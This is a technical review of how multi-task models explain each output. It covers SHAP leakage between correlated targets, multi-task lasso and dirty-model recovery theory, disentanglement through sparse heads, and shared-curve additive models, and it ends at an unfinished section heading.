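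(2u)² + (u + 3w)² = 5u² + 6uw + 9w²

This is largest at u ≈ 0.472 and w ≈ 0.882, where the heads' weights are 0.944 and 3.117. Multiplying out gives the functions in the table.

| Output | True function | Learned with width one | Learned with width two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2x₁ | 0.45x₁ + 0.83x₂ | 2x₁ |
| Second | x₁ + 3x₂ | 1.47x₁ + 2.75x₂ | x₁ + 3x₂ |

When both inputs equal 1, each input's SHAP value is its weight, so SHAP attributes 0.45 of the first output to x₁ and 0.83 to x₂. These values match the model's computation exactly, even though x₂ has no effect on the first target. Conditional and interventional SHAP agree here because the inputs are independent, so switching between them would not change the attributions. The explanations also show no difference between the outputs in the inputs' relative importance, since x₂ gets 1.87 times as much credit as x₁ for both.

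An accuracy check would reveal the problem in this case. The joint model explains 97% of the variance of the second target but only 22% of the first, which a separate model of width one would predict perfectly. The second target dominates partly because its variance is 10 and the first target's is 4. Putting both targets on the same scale before training reduces the error but does not remove it, because the first output becomes 1.32x₁ + 0.95x₂ in the original units. A very large loss weight on the first target would correct its explanation, but the second output would then be close to x₁, omitting the larger effect of x₂.

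With width two, the trunk can carry both inputs, so the model learns both functions exactly and the attributions are correct for both targets. This holds only if training minimizes prediction error alone. Suppose the loss is half the squared error plus a quarter of the sum of the squared weights in the trunk and heads. The best joint model of width two then predicts the first target with 1.51x₁ + 0.10x₂, while a separate model with the same penalty learns 1.5x₁. Extra width removes most of the leakage here, but with the penalty, the loss is still lowest when the two outputs share part of a feature.

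### When the inputs are correlated

When inputs are correlated, the explanation also depends on the version of SHAP. The conditional version bases v(S) on E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], while the interventional version ignores correlations between known and missing inputs but keeps those among the missing inputs.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, showed the difference between interventional and conditional SHAP with a model that outputs x₁. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the prediction is ½ above average. Interventional SHAP attributes all of this to x₁. Conditional SHAP attributes ¼ to each input, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. This does not violate Shapley's dummy axiom, because x₂ changes the expected output in the conditional game even though the model does not use x₂. They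 preferred the interventional version, arguing that a program's inputs cause its output whatever the causal relations among the real-world quantities they represent, so the right test is to set some inputs without changing the distribution of the rest.

Conditional SHAP can create large apparent leakage between targets. Suppose the inputs to the width-two model, which has learned 2x₁ and x₁ + 3x₂ exactly, are instead normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8. The table gives the attributions when both inputs equal 1.

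| SHAP version | First output: x₁, x₂ | Second output: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 2.0, 0.0 | 1.0, 3.0 |
| Conditional | 1.2, 0.8 | 1.8, 2.2 |

Conditional SHAP gives x₂ 40% of the credit for the first output, although neither the model's output nor the target depends on x₂. A separate model that had learned 2x₁ would get the same attributions, so comparing the two models would show that joint training was not responsible. As the correlation approaches 1, conditional SHAP splits the credit for each output equally between the inputs, and the two outputs' explanations differ only in scale.

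Interventional SHAP has the opposite weakness, in that it can give very different attributions for models that make nearly the same predictions. In a slightly simplified version of an example from Miroshnikov and colleagues, two inputs each equal a shared signal of variance 1 plus independent noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the predictions of the models x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ typically differ by only 0.14. Their interventional attributions to x₁ typically differ by about 1, while their conditional attributions are almost the same. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) proved in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* that similar predictions on realistic data guarantee similar conditional attributions. Their guarantee for interventional attributions requires the models to agree on unrealistic inputs too. However, conditional attributions can be less stable when the input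 changes slightly.

If a joint model and a separate one make close predictions, their conditional attributions will also be close, even if one model relies on x₁ and the other on x₂. Close conditional attributions are therefore weak evidence that joint training left the model's reasoning unchanged. Interventional attributions can reveal such a change. But two separate models trained from different random starting points might also divide the weight between x₁ and x₂ differently, so a fair comparison needs several models of each kind.

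### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues, who tied the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP to the purpose of the explanation, also found that changing the model can provide some of the benefit of conditional SHAP. In their simulated drug-response data, they replaced the sparse regression with an elastic net, which tends to spread weight across correlated genes. Interventional SHAP then recovered more of the true genes, about as many as conditional SHAP had recovered from the sparse model. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the calculations for conditional SHAP took six hours. In a joint model, though, spreading credit may not help to separate the targets, because if the drivers of two targets are correlated, both drivers can get credit for both outputs.

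Some researchers regarded the need to choose between the conditional and interventional versions as a flaw in the whole approach. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that both have serious problems, because the conditional version requires a further model of how the inputs relate and the interventional version relies on unrealistic inputs. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, which shares three authors with Chen and colleagues' paper, replies that correlated inputs cause the same difficulty for many other explanation methods, and even for the coefficients of a linear regression. It recommends the interventional version to find which inputs the model's formula uses, and the conditional version to find which inputs carry information about the prediction.

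Other papers have tried to separate the effects that the two versions combine differently. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses knowledge of how the inputs cause one another to split each attribution into a direct effect and an indirect effect through other inputs. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) also divides the attribution, to explain both the model and the dependencies among its inputs together. Dividing the attribution could be useful for joint models, because credit that reaches x₂ only through its correlation with x₁ would appear separately. However, the causal approach needs a causal graph, which is unknown in most applications.

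*cc-Shapley* (2026) addresses a further problem with conditioning, which can create a correlation where there was none. Suppose one measurement contains a disease signal plus background noise, and a second contains only the noise. The second is unrelated to the disease, but it becomes informative once the first is known because it helps remove the noise, so conditional attribution gives it credit. The paper's method intervenes on the other inputs instead of conditioning on them, so the credit goes to the measurement that contains the signal. This is closer to being faithful to the target, but it again requires causal knowledge.

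Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two versions generally agree only when the inputs are independent, and they ask authors to report which one they used. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts found a third version the clearest, although it draws every missing input independently and so produces even more unrealistic combinations than the interventional version. The clearest explanation is therefore not necessarily the most faithful.

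Many users may use the interventional version because it is their software's default. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for models built from decision trees, default to this version. The paper also found that existing packages for conditional importance did not provide confidence intervals with proven coverage, which it aims to provide. Without such intervals, it is hard to tell whether a small difference in conditional importance between a joint model and a separate one is more than estimation error.

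## Theory and simulation on finding the inputs that matter to each output

It is hard to tell whether a joint model has learned the wrong function for an output on real data, because nobody knows the right one. Statisticians have therefore studied the problem in linear models whose true weights they chose. In a linear model, interventional SHAP assigns credit to an input only if its weight is nonzero, so an explanation points to the right inputs if the fitted model has nonzero weights on exactly the inputs whose true weights are nonzero. The theory gives the number of examples that joint and separate models need to achieve this.

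### How the multi-task lasso selects inputs

The lasso is a standard way to fit a linear model that uses few inputs. For one output and n examples, it minimises

‖y − Xβ‖² / 2n + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

Here y holds the target's values, X holds the inputs, β holds the weights, ‖·‖² is a sum of squares, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The lasso gives an input a nonzero weight only if the input's covariance with the remaining error would exceed λ were that weight zero, so it sets most weights to exactly zero.

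The multi-task lasso fits all the outputs at once, with one penalty term per input:

Σₖ ‖yₖ − Xₖβₖ‖² / 2n + λ Σⱼ ‖(βⱼ₁, …, βⱼᵣ)‖

The last part measures the combined size of input j's weights on all r outputs. *Support union recovery in high-dimensional multivariate regression* (Obozinski, Wainwright and Jordan, 2008) used the square root of the sum of their squares. *Simultaneous support recovery in high dimensions* (Negahban and Wainwright, 2009) used the largest absolute weight.

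Both versions tend to keep or drop an input for all outputs together, because once an input has a large weight on one output, a small weight on another adds little or nothing to the penalty. Suppose an input has a weight of 1 on output 1. Giving it a weight of 0.1 on output 2 raises the penalty from 1 to 1.1 with two separate lassos, but only to 1.005 with the square-root version and not at all with the largest-weight version.

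Joint training also combines evidence from both outputs when selecting inputs. If an input's covariances with the two remaining errors are c₁ and c₂, the largest-weight version keeps the input when |c₁| + |c₂| exceeds λ. If both covariances are 0.6λ, the joint model keeps the input, while two separate lassos with the same λ would drop it. Keeping the input helps if it matters to both outputs.

If it matters to only one, the joint model will usually give it a small weight on the other too, because nothing pushes that weight to zero. Negahban and Wainwright illustrate this with made-up estimates for three outputs:

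| Input | True weights on outputs 1, 2 and 3 | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 0, −3 | 1.9, 0.1, −2.9 |
| Second | 2, 4, 0 | 1.7, 3.9, −0.1 |

The model has found the right two inputs, but an explanation of output 2 would attribute part of that output to the first input, which has no effect on it. One remedy is to count an input only for the output on which its weight is largest. Under the conditions of their theorem, this never includes a wrong input, but here it would leave output 1 with no inputs. A better remedy is to use the joint model only to choose a shortlist of inputs, then refit each output on that shortlist and discard small weights. Obozinski and colleagues proved that this recovers each output's inputs if every true weight is large enough.

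### How much overlap joint fitting needs

Negahban and Wainwright worked out exactly when joint fitting pays for two outputs. Each output depends on s of the p available inputs, and a fraction α of those s inputs is common to both. To find every relevant input with the right sign and no others, separate lassos need about

2s log(p − s)

examples per output, while the largest-weight version of the multi-task lasso needs about

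(4 − 3α) s log(p − (2 − α)s)

When s is small relative to p, the two logarithms are nearly equal, so joint fitting needs fewer examples than separate fitting only if 4 − 3α is less than 2, which means the outputs must share more than two thirds of their relevant inputs. With 1,000 inputs, of which 10 matter to each output, separate fitting needs about 138 examples. Joint fitting needs about 90 when the overlap is 90%, but about 214 when it is 30%.

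The thresholds depend on when an irrelevant input enters the model. The penalty shrinks the relevant weights, so part of each relevant input's effect stays in the residual, and an irrelevant input may correlate with that residual by chance. In units of λ, a separate lasso leaves a remainder of 1 for each of the s relevant inputs, so the chance covariances have a variance of about s/n. The largest of roughly p such covariances is about √(2(s/n) log p), which stays below the entry limit of 1 if n exceeds 2s log p.

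In the joint model, the limit of 1 applies to the sum of an input's covariances with both errors. A relevant input that only one output uses still leaves a remainder of 1 on that output. An input with equal weights on both leaves ½ on each, because the two weights share one penalty, and the squares of these remainders add up to ½. The sum of the two chance covariances therefore has variance

[2(1 − α)s + αs/2] / n = (4 − 3α)s / 2n

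and the same calculation as before gives (4 − 3α)s log p. With no overlap, the sum is noisier than either covariance alone but has to stay below the same limit, so joint fitting needs twice as many examples as separate fitting.

These results assume that the inputs are independent and normally distributed, that the noise is independent across outputs, and that the relevant weights are large enough to detect. They also assume that each output has its own n examples, as with exam marks from different schools. The formulas are limits for large problems, but simulations with 128 to 512 inputs matched them closely. The formulas count even one wrong input as failure, so a model with slightly too few examples might still find most of the right inputs.

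The most fragile assumption is that each shared input has nearly the same absolute weight on both outputs. If the absolute weights differ by more than λ on every shared input, the factor 4 − 3α becomes 4 − 2α. Joint fitting then needs about 152 examples at 90% overlap, more than separate fitting, and it gains nothing even when the outputs share all their inputs. With 1,000 inputs, 90 examples and a noise variance of 1, the theorem requires a λ of about 0.4, so even weights of 1 and 1.5 differ by more than λ. If the other shared weights match exactly, joint fitting at 90% overlap loses its advantage once the weights of about 78% of the shared inputs differ by more than λ.

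### Similar targets can gain the least

When all outputs have values for the same examples, the similarity of the targets matters in a different way. Obozinski and colleagues studied this case with the square-root penalty. For independent inputs, the number of examples needed is about

2ψ log(p − s)

where s now counts the inputs that matter to at least one output. To compute ψ, one takes each relevant input's weights on all the outputs, scales them to a total length of 1, and stacks them as the rows of a matrix Z. Then ψ is the largest eigenvalue of ZᵀZ. It lies between s/K and s for K outputs.

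If two outputs use the same s inputs and all the weights have the same absolute size, the formula simplifies to ψ = (s/2)(1 + |r|), where r is the correlation between the two targets before noise. With 1,000 inputs and 10 relevant ones, joint fitting needs about 69 examples if the targets are uncorrelated, 103 if their correlation is 0.5, and 138 if they are identical. Separate fitting also needs 138. Joint fitting therefore helps most when the targets are uncorrelated but use the same inputs, like the earlier a + b and a − b.

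Averaging two copies of the same target reduces the noise, but with many inputs and few examples, chance correlations between relevant and irrelevant inputs cause more trouble than noise in the targets. These correlations are the same for identical targets measured on the same examples, so the second copy doesn't reduce them. Under Negahban and Wainwright's formula, identical targets halve the number of examples needed per output, from 138 to 69, but only because each output has its own examples, so the total is still 138.

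The square-root penalty is also safer than the largest-weight penalty. Obozinski and colleagues proved that joint fitting with the square-root penalty never needs more examples than separate fitting to find the full list of relevant inputs, provided those inputs are uncorrelated with one another. Joint fitting neither helps nor hurts when the outputs have no relevant inputs in common. In simulations with two outputs and up to 1,024 inputs, the success rates rose from near 0 to near 1 where the theory predicted. Even when neighbouring inputs had a correlation of 0.5, uncorrelated targets gained the most from joint fitting.

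However, the guarantee does not cover correlated relevant inputs. In one of their examples, two outputs each have a single driver of their own. If the correlation between the drivers is 0.9 or −0.9, ψ is 1.9 times as large for joint fitting as for separate fitting. One target's driver can most easily serve as a proxy for the other's when the two are strongly correlated like this.

### The dirty model

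Jalali, Ravikumar and Sanghavi (2011), in *A Dirty Model for Multiple Sparse Regression*, proposed a way to share inputs without forcing outputs to share them. They write each output's weights as the sum of two parts, βₖ = bₖ + sₖ, and minimise

Σₖ ‖yₖ − Xₖ(bₖ + sₖ)‖² / 2n + λ_b Σⱼ maxₖ |bⱼₖ| + λ_s Σⱼ Σₖ |sⱼₖ|

The first part, b, has the largest-weight penalty and holds what the outputs share. The second part, s, has an ordinary lasso penalty and holds what is specific to one output. The model is called "dirty" because real data rarely fit either structure cleanly.

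For two outputs, their theorem sets λ_b to √2 (about 1.41) times λ_s. An input with a weight of 1 on one output then has a penalty of λ_s in the specific part and 1.41λ_s in the shared part, so the model uses the specific part. If the input has a weight of 1 on both outputs, the penalty is 2λ_s in the specific part but still 1.41λ_s in the shared part, so the model uses the shared part. If the weights are 1 and 0.6, the penalty is smallest when the shared part holds 0.6 for both outputs and the specific part holds the remaining 0.4 for the first.

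Small stray weights now also increase the penalty. If an input already has a weight on output 1, each unit of weight on output 2 adds a further 0.41λ_s. With independent inputs and enough examples, this keeps the stray weights at exactly zero.

The number of examples needed falls to (2 − α)s log(p − (2 − α)s). The table compares the three methods for 1,000 inputs, 10 of them relevant to each output.

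| Overlap | Separate lassos | Multi-task lasso (largest weight) | Dirty model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 138 | 276 | 138 |
| 30% | 138 | 214 | 117 |
| 67% | 138 | 138 | 92 |
| 90% | 138 | 90 | 76 |
| 100% | 138 | 69 | 69 |

At low overlap, the multi-task lasso has to keep the sum of two chance covariances below the limit for a single covariance. The dirty model has a limit of λ_s for each output alone and 1.41λ_s for the sum. The higher limit makes up for the sum's extra noise, which removes the disadvantage at low overlap and keeps most of the gain at high overlap. The result again assumes independent inputs and shared weights of similar size, although Jalali and colleagues found that unequal sizes matter much less for this model.

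They also tried the dirty model on 2,000 images of handwritten digits, with 649 features per image and ten targets, one for each digit. With 10 training images per digit, it misclassified 8.6% of test images, compared with 9.9% for the multi-task lasso and 10.8% for separate lassos. With 40 per digit, the error rates were 2.2%, 3.2% and 2.8%, respectively.

The counts of nonzero weights show how specific the explanations were to each digit. With 10 images per digit, the multi-task lasso used 170 features and gave each one a nonzero weight on all ten outputs, for 1,700 weights in total. The separate lassos used 123 features, each for 4.4 outputs on average. The dirty model used each of its features for 9.7 outputs on average. It predicted best, but its list of features for each digit would have been nearly the same for all ten. Nobody knows which features truly matter to each digit, so the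 separate lassos' shorter lists may not have been more accurate.

*A New Greedy Algorithm for Multiple Sparse Regression* (2012) presents a version that builds the model step by step. At each step, the algorithm compares the best way to add one input to one output with the best way to add one input to all outputs. It divides the improvement from the shared addition by a number between 1 and the number of outputs, makes whichever addition scores higher, and re-estimates the weights. A larger divisor makes the algorithm less likely to choose the shared addition. The same choice between shared and specific parts arises in additive models, where outputs can share whole curves instead of single weights.

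### Leakage when the drivers correlate

Most of these theorems assume independent inputs, but the effect of correlated inputs is easy to calculate in a small case. Suppose target 1 equals x₁ and target 2 equals x₂, with no noise and unlimited data. Both inputs have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Each method below uses a penalty of 0.1 per unit of weight for an input that only one output uses.

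| Method | Function learned for target 2 |
|---|---|
| Separate lasso | 0.90x₂ |
| Dirty model | 0.11x₁ + 0.81x₂ |
| Multi-task lasso, square root | 0.16x₁ + 0.77x₂ |
| Multi-task lasso, largest weight | 0.22x₁ + 0.72x₂ |

For the second output, the separate lasso shrinks the weight on x₂ and sets the weight on x₁ to zero. In the joint models, the first output already uses x₁, so using it for the second output as well adds little to the penalty. The second output can therefore use x₁ to offset some of the shrinkage on x₂. When both inputs equal 1, interventional SHAP attributes nearly a quarter of the credit for the second output to x₁ under the largest-weight penalty, although x₁ has no effect on target 2.

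An accuracy check would hardly reveal this, because the separate lasso explains 99% of the variance of target 2 and the worst joint model still explains 97%. More data would help only if the penalty also weakened, as it normally does when the number of examples grows.

The comparison also isolates the effect of joint training, because the separate lasso, unlike Mohamud and Brink's single-target model, does not split its weight between the correlated inputs. All the leakage in the table therefore comes from the way the joint penalties share inputs. The dirty model still leaks because its penalty for using an input on a second output is 0.41 of the full penalty, which is below the correlation of 0.8. If the correlation were below 0.41, the model would give x₁ no weight on target 2.

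### Recovering hidden factors with sparse heads

In all these models, the inputs are the candidate causes. But a network that predicts targets from images has to build features out of pixels, and a useful explanation may refer to those features (e.g. the object's size affected this output, but its colour did not). Such an explanation makes sense only if each feature in the trunk corresponds to one real factor.

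Accuracy alone cannot ensure this. Suppose the two targets equal the real factors, z₁ and z₂. A trunk that computes m₁ = z₁ + z₂ and m₂ = z₁ − z₂ works as well as one that computes z₁ and z₂, because the heads can recover the factors as (m₁ + m₂)/2 and (m₁ − m₂)/2. Attributions to the pixels would be identical for the two trunks, since their predictions are the same. But attributions to the trunk's features would differ, and with the mixed trunk both features would appear to matter to both outputs.

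Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* that sparse heads can resolve this ambiguity. In the example, each head needs one feature on the unmixed trunk and two on the mixed trunk. If training requires each head to use no more features than its target has real factors, only the unmixed trunk can predict perfectly. In general, the learned features must then equal the real factors, apart from their order and scale. Researchers call such features disentangled.

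The theorem assumes unlimited data and targets drawn from a suitable distribution, each a simple function of a weighted sum of the factors. The targets also have to vary in two ways:

- Their weights must point in enough different directions to involve every factor separately. This alone identifies the factors up to a linear mixture.
- For every factor, the targets that do not use it must together use all the others. This rules out the mixtures, provided that the weights of targets with the same factors also vary enough.

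Targets that always depend on the same factors fail the second condition. If every target that depends on an object's size also depends on its shape, and vice versa, separating the two does not benefit any head. Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that such groups of factors would stay mixed while the other factors separated.

Targets can also correlate because their factors do, and the theorem allows this. Its conditions depend on which factors the targets use, not on how strongly the targets correlate. If target 1 depends only on size and target 2 only on shape, the conditions hold even if large objects are usually round. With limited data, strongly correlated factors would still be harder to tell apart, because few examples have one without the other.

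Lachapelle and colleagues tested the idea on computer-generated images of three-dimensional shapes. They made each target a weighted sum of a few factors plus noise, and varied the correlation between the factors. Heads trained with a lasso penalty of suitable strength recovered the individual factors well, even at high correlations. Training heads without a sparsity penalty and then searching for statistically independent features worked much worse when the factors were strongly correlated.

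The strength of the penalty is hard to choose. Practitioners usually choose it by testing predictions on new examples, but a mixed trunk can predict as well as an unmixed one, so good predictions are little evidence that the features match the factors. The researchers could check the match in the experiment because they knew the factors, but they would need some other guide for real images. Designers of image-attribute predictors have also tried penalties that discourage different heads from using the same features.

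### Recovering hidden factors with many tasks

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, reached a related result without sparse heads. Their networks receive a series of noisy observations of a point whose coordinates are the hidden factors. Each task is a yes-or-no question about which side of a straight boundary the point lies on. The network must answer all the questions at once and give the right probability for each.

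These probabilities reveal the point's position. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network has seen t observations, the estimated distance from boundary i is

dᵢ = (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of a yes and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A probability of 50% puts the point on the boundary. With σ = 0.2 and 20 observations, a probability of 97.5% puts it about 0.09 away. With at least as many boundaries as factors, in sufficiently different directions, the distances determine the position. A network that gives the right probabilities must therefore encode its best estimate of every factor. With the usual S-shaped output function, a weighted sum of its internal activity is approximately enough to read off each factor.

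The argument depends on noise. Without it, the right probabilities would all be 0 or 1, and a point just beyond the boundary would get the same answer as one far away. The experiments supported this. A network trained without noise in its inputs did not learn a smooth map of the factors, and adding extra noise during training improved the map, even though it lowered accuracy on the training tasks to just over 90%.

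In the main experiment with two factors, the researchers trained a linear readout of the factors on three quarters of the space and tested it on the remaining quarter. The readout explained 96% of the variance in that quarter, compared with 97% when they trained it on all four. With more factors, the readout was poor when there were fewer tasks than factors and improved once there were at least as many. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, did almost perfectly once the number of tasks reached the number of factors, while recurrent networks often needed more tasks.

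The formula for combining the distances also explains why strongly correlated targets identify the factors less precisely. Let C be the matrix whose rows give the directions of the boundaries. The position estimate multiplies the distances by (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ, which magnifies errors when the directions are nearly parallel. Suppose two tasks each test a weighted sum of the same two independent factors, which have equal variance, and the two sums have correlation r. If the distances have independent errors of equal size, the error in the least certain direction is 1/√(1 − r) times as large as with uncorrelated tasks. That is about 3 times as large at a correlation of 0.9 and 10 times at 0.99. At such high correlations, both tasks measure nearly the same combination of factors, and only the small difference between them carries information about the rest. The boundaries in the experiments were spread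 out or random, so most pairs of tasks were less alike than this.

This result identifies less than the theorem on sparse heads does. If one weighted sum of the network's activity gives size and another gives colour, other weighted sums give any mixture of the two equally well. Someone who has labels for size can find it in the trunk, but they can't tell from the trunk alone that size is the real factor rather than some mixture. Most single units in the trained networks responded to both factors, so an explanation that listed the most active units would have mixed size and colour even where the network had encoded them accurately.

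## Additive models whose explanation of each output is exact

Generalized additive models avoid the mixed features of a shared trunk by processing each input separately and then summing the results. They are usually somewhat less accurate, but the explanation of each output describes the model exactly. The explanation can still be wrong about the target, and joint training can contribute to the error.

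### Curves that are the computation

A generalized additive model has the form

g(E[y]) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Each fᵢ is a curve that depends on one input, and β is a constant. The link function g converts the expected outcome to a scale on which effects add up, usually the log-odds for a yes-or-no target. Linear regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

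To get a prediction, one reads the height of each curve at the value of its input and adds the heights. Anyone with the graphs could do this by hand, so the graphs describe the model completely. Practitioners normally centre each curve to average zero over the training data. Otherwise they could raise one curve and lower another by the same amount without changing any prediction.

In an additive model, revealing xᵢ changes the expected prediction by fᵢ(xᵢ) minus its average, whichever other inputs are known. Interventional SHAP therefore returns the height of the centred curve, so it adds nothing to the curve itself. Conditional SHAP would still spread credit over correlated inputs.

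*dnamite* (2025) presents a software package for these models and makes clear that the curves are exact only on the scale of the link function. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability from 50% to 73%, but from 90% to only 96%. An input's effect on the probability therefore depends on the other inputs, although its effect on the log-odds does not.

### Several small networks per input

Statisticians first built the curves from smooth splines, and later from decision trees. In *Neural Additive Models* (2020), Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues used a small neural network for each curve and trained all the networks together. Their model predicted deaths in intensive care about as well as an unrestricted network, but its error on Californian house prices was 14% higher.

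The joint version gives each input several subnetworks and each output its own weights over them. Siems, Schambach and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Neural Additive Models for Inventory Management*, write the prediction for output t as

ŷₜ = βₜ + Σᵢ Σₛ wₜᵢₛ fᵢₛ(xᵢ)

All outputs share fᵢₛ, which is subnetwork s for input i. Only the weights w and the constants β are specific to an output. Collecting the terms for one input gives the final curve for output t and input i:

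fₜᵢ(xᵢ) = Σₛ wₜᵢₛ fᵢₛ(xᵢ)

A reader needs only these final curves and can ignore the subnetworks. If two subnetworks for age compute the curves a and b, the final age curve might be a + b for one output and a − b for another, while a third output might have both weights set to zero, so that age has no effect on it.

This design shares less than an ordinary trunk does, because each shared component is a function of a single input. In the earlier width-one example, the trunk could pass on only a mixture of two inputs, but an additive model with one subnetwork per input could learn both functions exactly. Having too few subnetworks can distort the shape of a curve, but it doesn't make an output depend on another target's driver.

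Siems and colleagues used the design to reorder stock at three stages of a simulated supply chain, based on current inventories and recent orders. It earned a typical total reward of 793, compared with 730 for an ordinary network, so leaving out interactions between inputs did not visibly hurt performance. The outputs here are the model's own decisions rather than estimates of something in the world, so a manager who wants to know why the model ordered 50 units needs an explanation faithful to the model, which the curves provide.

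### Six tasks with two curves in common

Agarwal and colleagues tested joint training on six simulated tasks with three inputs. All six tasks used the same curve for x₀ and the same curve for x₁. For x₂, they used sin(10x₂), cos(15x₂), their sum, or the negative of one of these. Two subnetworks for x₂ would therefore have been enough, but the researchers provided six per input because the right number would be unknown with real data. They trained on 2,500 examples, tested on 10,000 and repeated the experiment 20 times.

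The average squared error was 1.083 for separate models and 0.712 for the joint model, which is 34% lower. The reduction was between 25% and 47% on each task, and the joint model did better in 119 of the 120 comparisons. These percentages understate the gain because noise in the targets, which no model can remove, adds about 0.69 to each average. The joint model removed roughly 95% of the separate models' remaining error.

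Joint training also improved the curves. In a typical run, the joint model's curves for x₂ closely followed the true ones, while the separate model for the first task fit its curve poorly. The joint model could use the data from all six tasks to learn the curves they had in common. Extra capacity does not explain the difference, since separate models with several subnetworks per input were at best slightly better than those with one.

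This is good evidence that joint training can make explanations more faithful to the target as well as more accurate. But the simulation favoured sharing because every input mattered to every task. It therefore could not show whether a joint model explains one target using an input that affects only another.

### One target in two populations

The second test used data on reoffending by defendants in Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had published to examine COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Agarwal and colleagues treated reoffending by women and by men as two tasks. Joint training hardly changed accuracy. The chance that the model ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender rose from 71.6% to 72.3% for women and from 73.5% to 73.7% for men, and both increases are well within the variation between test sets.

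A single model for everyone predicted a higher risk for Black defendants than for white or Asian ones. In the two-output model, the men's curve for race looked similar, as expected, since men make up 81% of the data. The women's curve showed a lower risk for Black women, and a higher risk for white and Hispanic women, than for men of the same groups. The seriousness of the charge mattered almost twice as much for women as for men.

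The COMPAS test has one target in two populations, men and women, like exam marks from different schools, so there is no correlation between two targets that could distort the model. The baseline was also one model for both sexes rather than a separate model for each. In an additive model, sex as an ordinary input can only shift the predicted log-odds by a constant, whereas two outputs allow every curve to differ by sex. Two separate models would also allow this, though the women's would have much less data. The test shows that output-specific curves can reveal differences that a pooled model hides, but it provides little evidence about joint training on correlated targets.

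### A small dictionary of curves for thousands of targets

A model with thousands of outputs is hard to read even when its curves are exact, because nobody can inspect them all. In *Multi-task additive models with shared transfer functions based on dictionary learning*, Fawzi, Sinn and Frossard (2015) addressed this by giving each input a small set of candidate curves. For each input, a task may use at most one of these curves, multiplied by a nonnegative weight. The limit of one curve stops tasks from mixing candidates into new curves. The nonnegative weight ensures that tasks with the same curve respond in the same direction. Without it, a single curve could represent demand that rises with temperature in one home and falls in another.

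One study fitted a shared additive model to electricity use at 4,066 homes and businesses in Ireland, with the hour, the day of the week and the time of year as inputs. Separate additive models need 12,198 curves. The shared model had five candidate curves per input, or ten counting their mirror images, so it used at most 30. Its test error was 2.7, compared with 2.6 for the separate models and 3.1 for linear models. When training data were scarce, a version with only two candidate curves per input, not counting mirror images, did better than the separate models.

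The choice of curve also matched facts not given to the model. In the version with two candidates, the model used an hour-of-day curve that peaks in the evening for 89% of homes and one that is high during the day for 68% of businesses. It used the same day-of-week curve for 93% of businesses open only on weekdays.

In another experiment, Fawzi and colleagues treated the 24 hours of the day as separate tasks in forecasting total electricity demand. With four candidates per input, the error was 0.17, slightly below the 0.18 of 24 separate models. The daytime temperature curve rose more in hot weather, which suggests air conditioning, and the night and early-morning curve rose more in cold weather, which suggests heating.

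Their method for choosing curves works best when the inputs are nearly independent. They proved that it picks the right curves, given the true candidates and no noise, if

μ_same + 2(p − 1)μ_different < 1

Here p is the number of inputs, μ_same is the largest absolute correlation between two candidates for the same input, and μ_different is the largest between candidates for different inputs. On the Irish data the values were 0.87 and 0.01, so the left side was 0.91. If μ_different had been 0.04, the left side would have been 1.03 and the guarantee would not have applied. Calendar inputs are almost independent by construction, but most inputs are not. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work when the condition fails.

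### How many curves to share

Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, shared parts of the curves across inputs as well. One network computes about 100 basis functions, and every input's curve is a weighted sum of them:

fᵢ(xᵢ) = Σₖ aᵢₖ hₖ(xᵢ)

The curve for x₁ still depends only on x₁, so it remains an exact description. For each output, the standard version multiplies this curve by a single weight, so an input's curves differ between outputs only in scale and sign.

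A small example shows the downside of this restriction. Suppose three households' electricity use depends on temperature. Let a be a straight line and b a U-shaped curve, both centred with variance 1, and uncorrelated with each other. The true curves are a for the first household, b for the second and a + b for the third. With unlimited data and equal weight on each squared error, the best fits are as follows.

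| Design | Household 1 | Household 2 | Household 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One curve, rescaled for each output | 0.5a + 0.5b | 0.5a + 0.5b | a + b |
| Two curves, each output picks one | 0.72a + 0.45b | b | 1.17a + 0.72b |
| Two curves, mixed freely | a | b | a + b |

With one shared curve, the first two households get identical explanations although their true curves are uncorrelated, and the model explains only half the variance of each. If each output picks one of two curves, two of the three households have to share one. Pairing the second household with the third would fit equally well, so whose curve is distorted may depend on where training starts. If each output can instead mix the two curves freely, the model gets all three households right. But free mixing would also allow thousands of households to have thousands of different curves, which the dictionary was meant to prevent.

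The best number of subnetworks therefore depends on how many outputs the reader wants to understand. A reader interested in one output has one curve per input to look at under any of these designs, so free mixing with many subnetworks is the better choice. A reader who wants an overview of thousands of outputs may accept some distortion to get a short list of shapes.

Using one subnetwork instead of five can reduce accuracy only slightly. When Radenovic and colleagues predicted which of seven types of tree cover grew on a plot of land, accuracy was 73.7% with one subnetwork and 74.4% with five, which required five times as many parameters. Sharing across inputs also made the curves more stable. When they trained 100 models of house prices from different random starting points, the curves' average standard deviation was 0.99 for neural additive models and 0.20 for Neural Basis Models.

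### Selecting inputs and adding time lags

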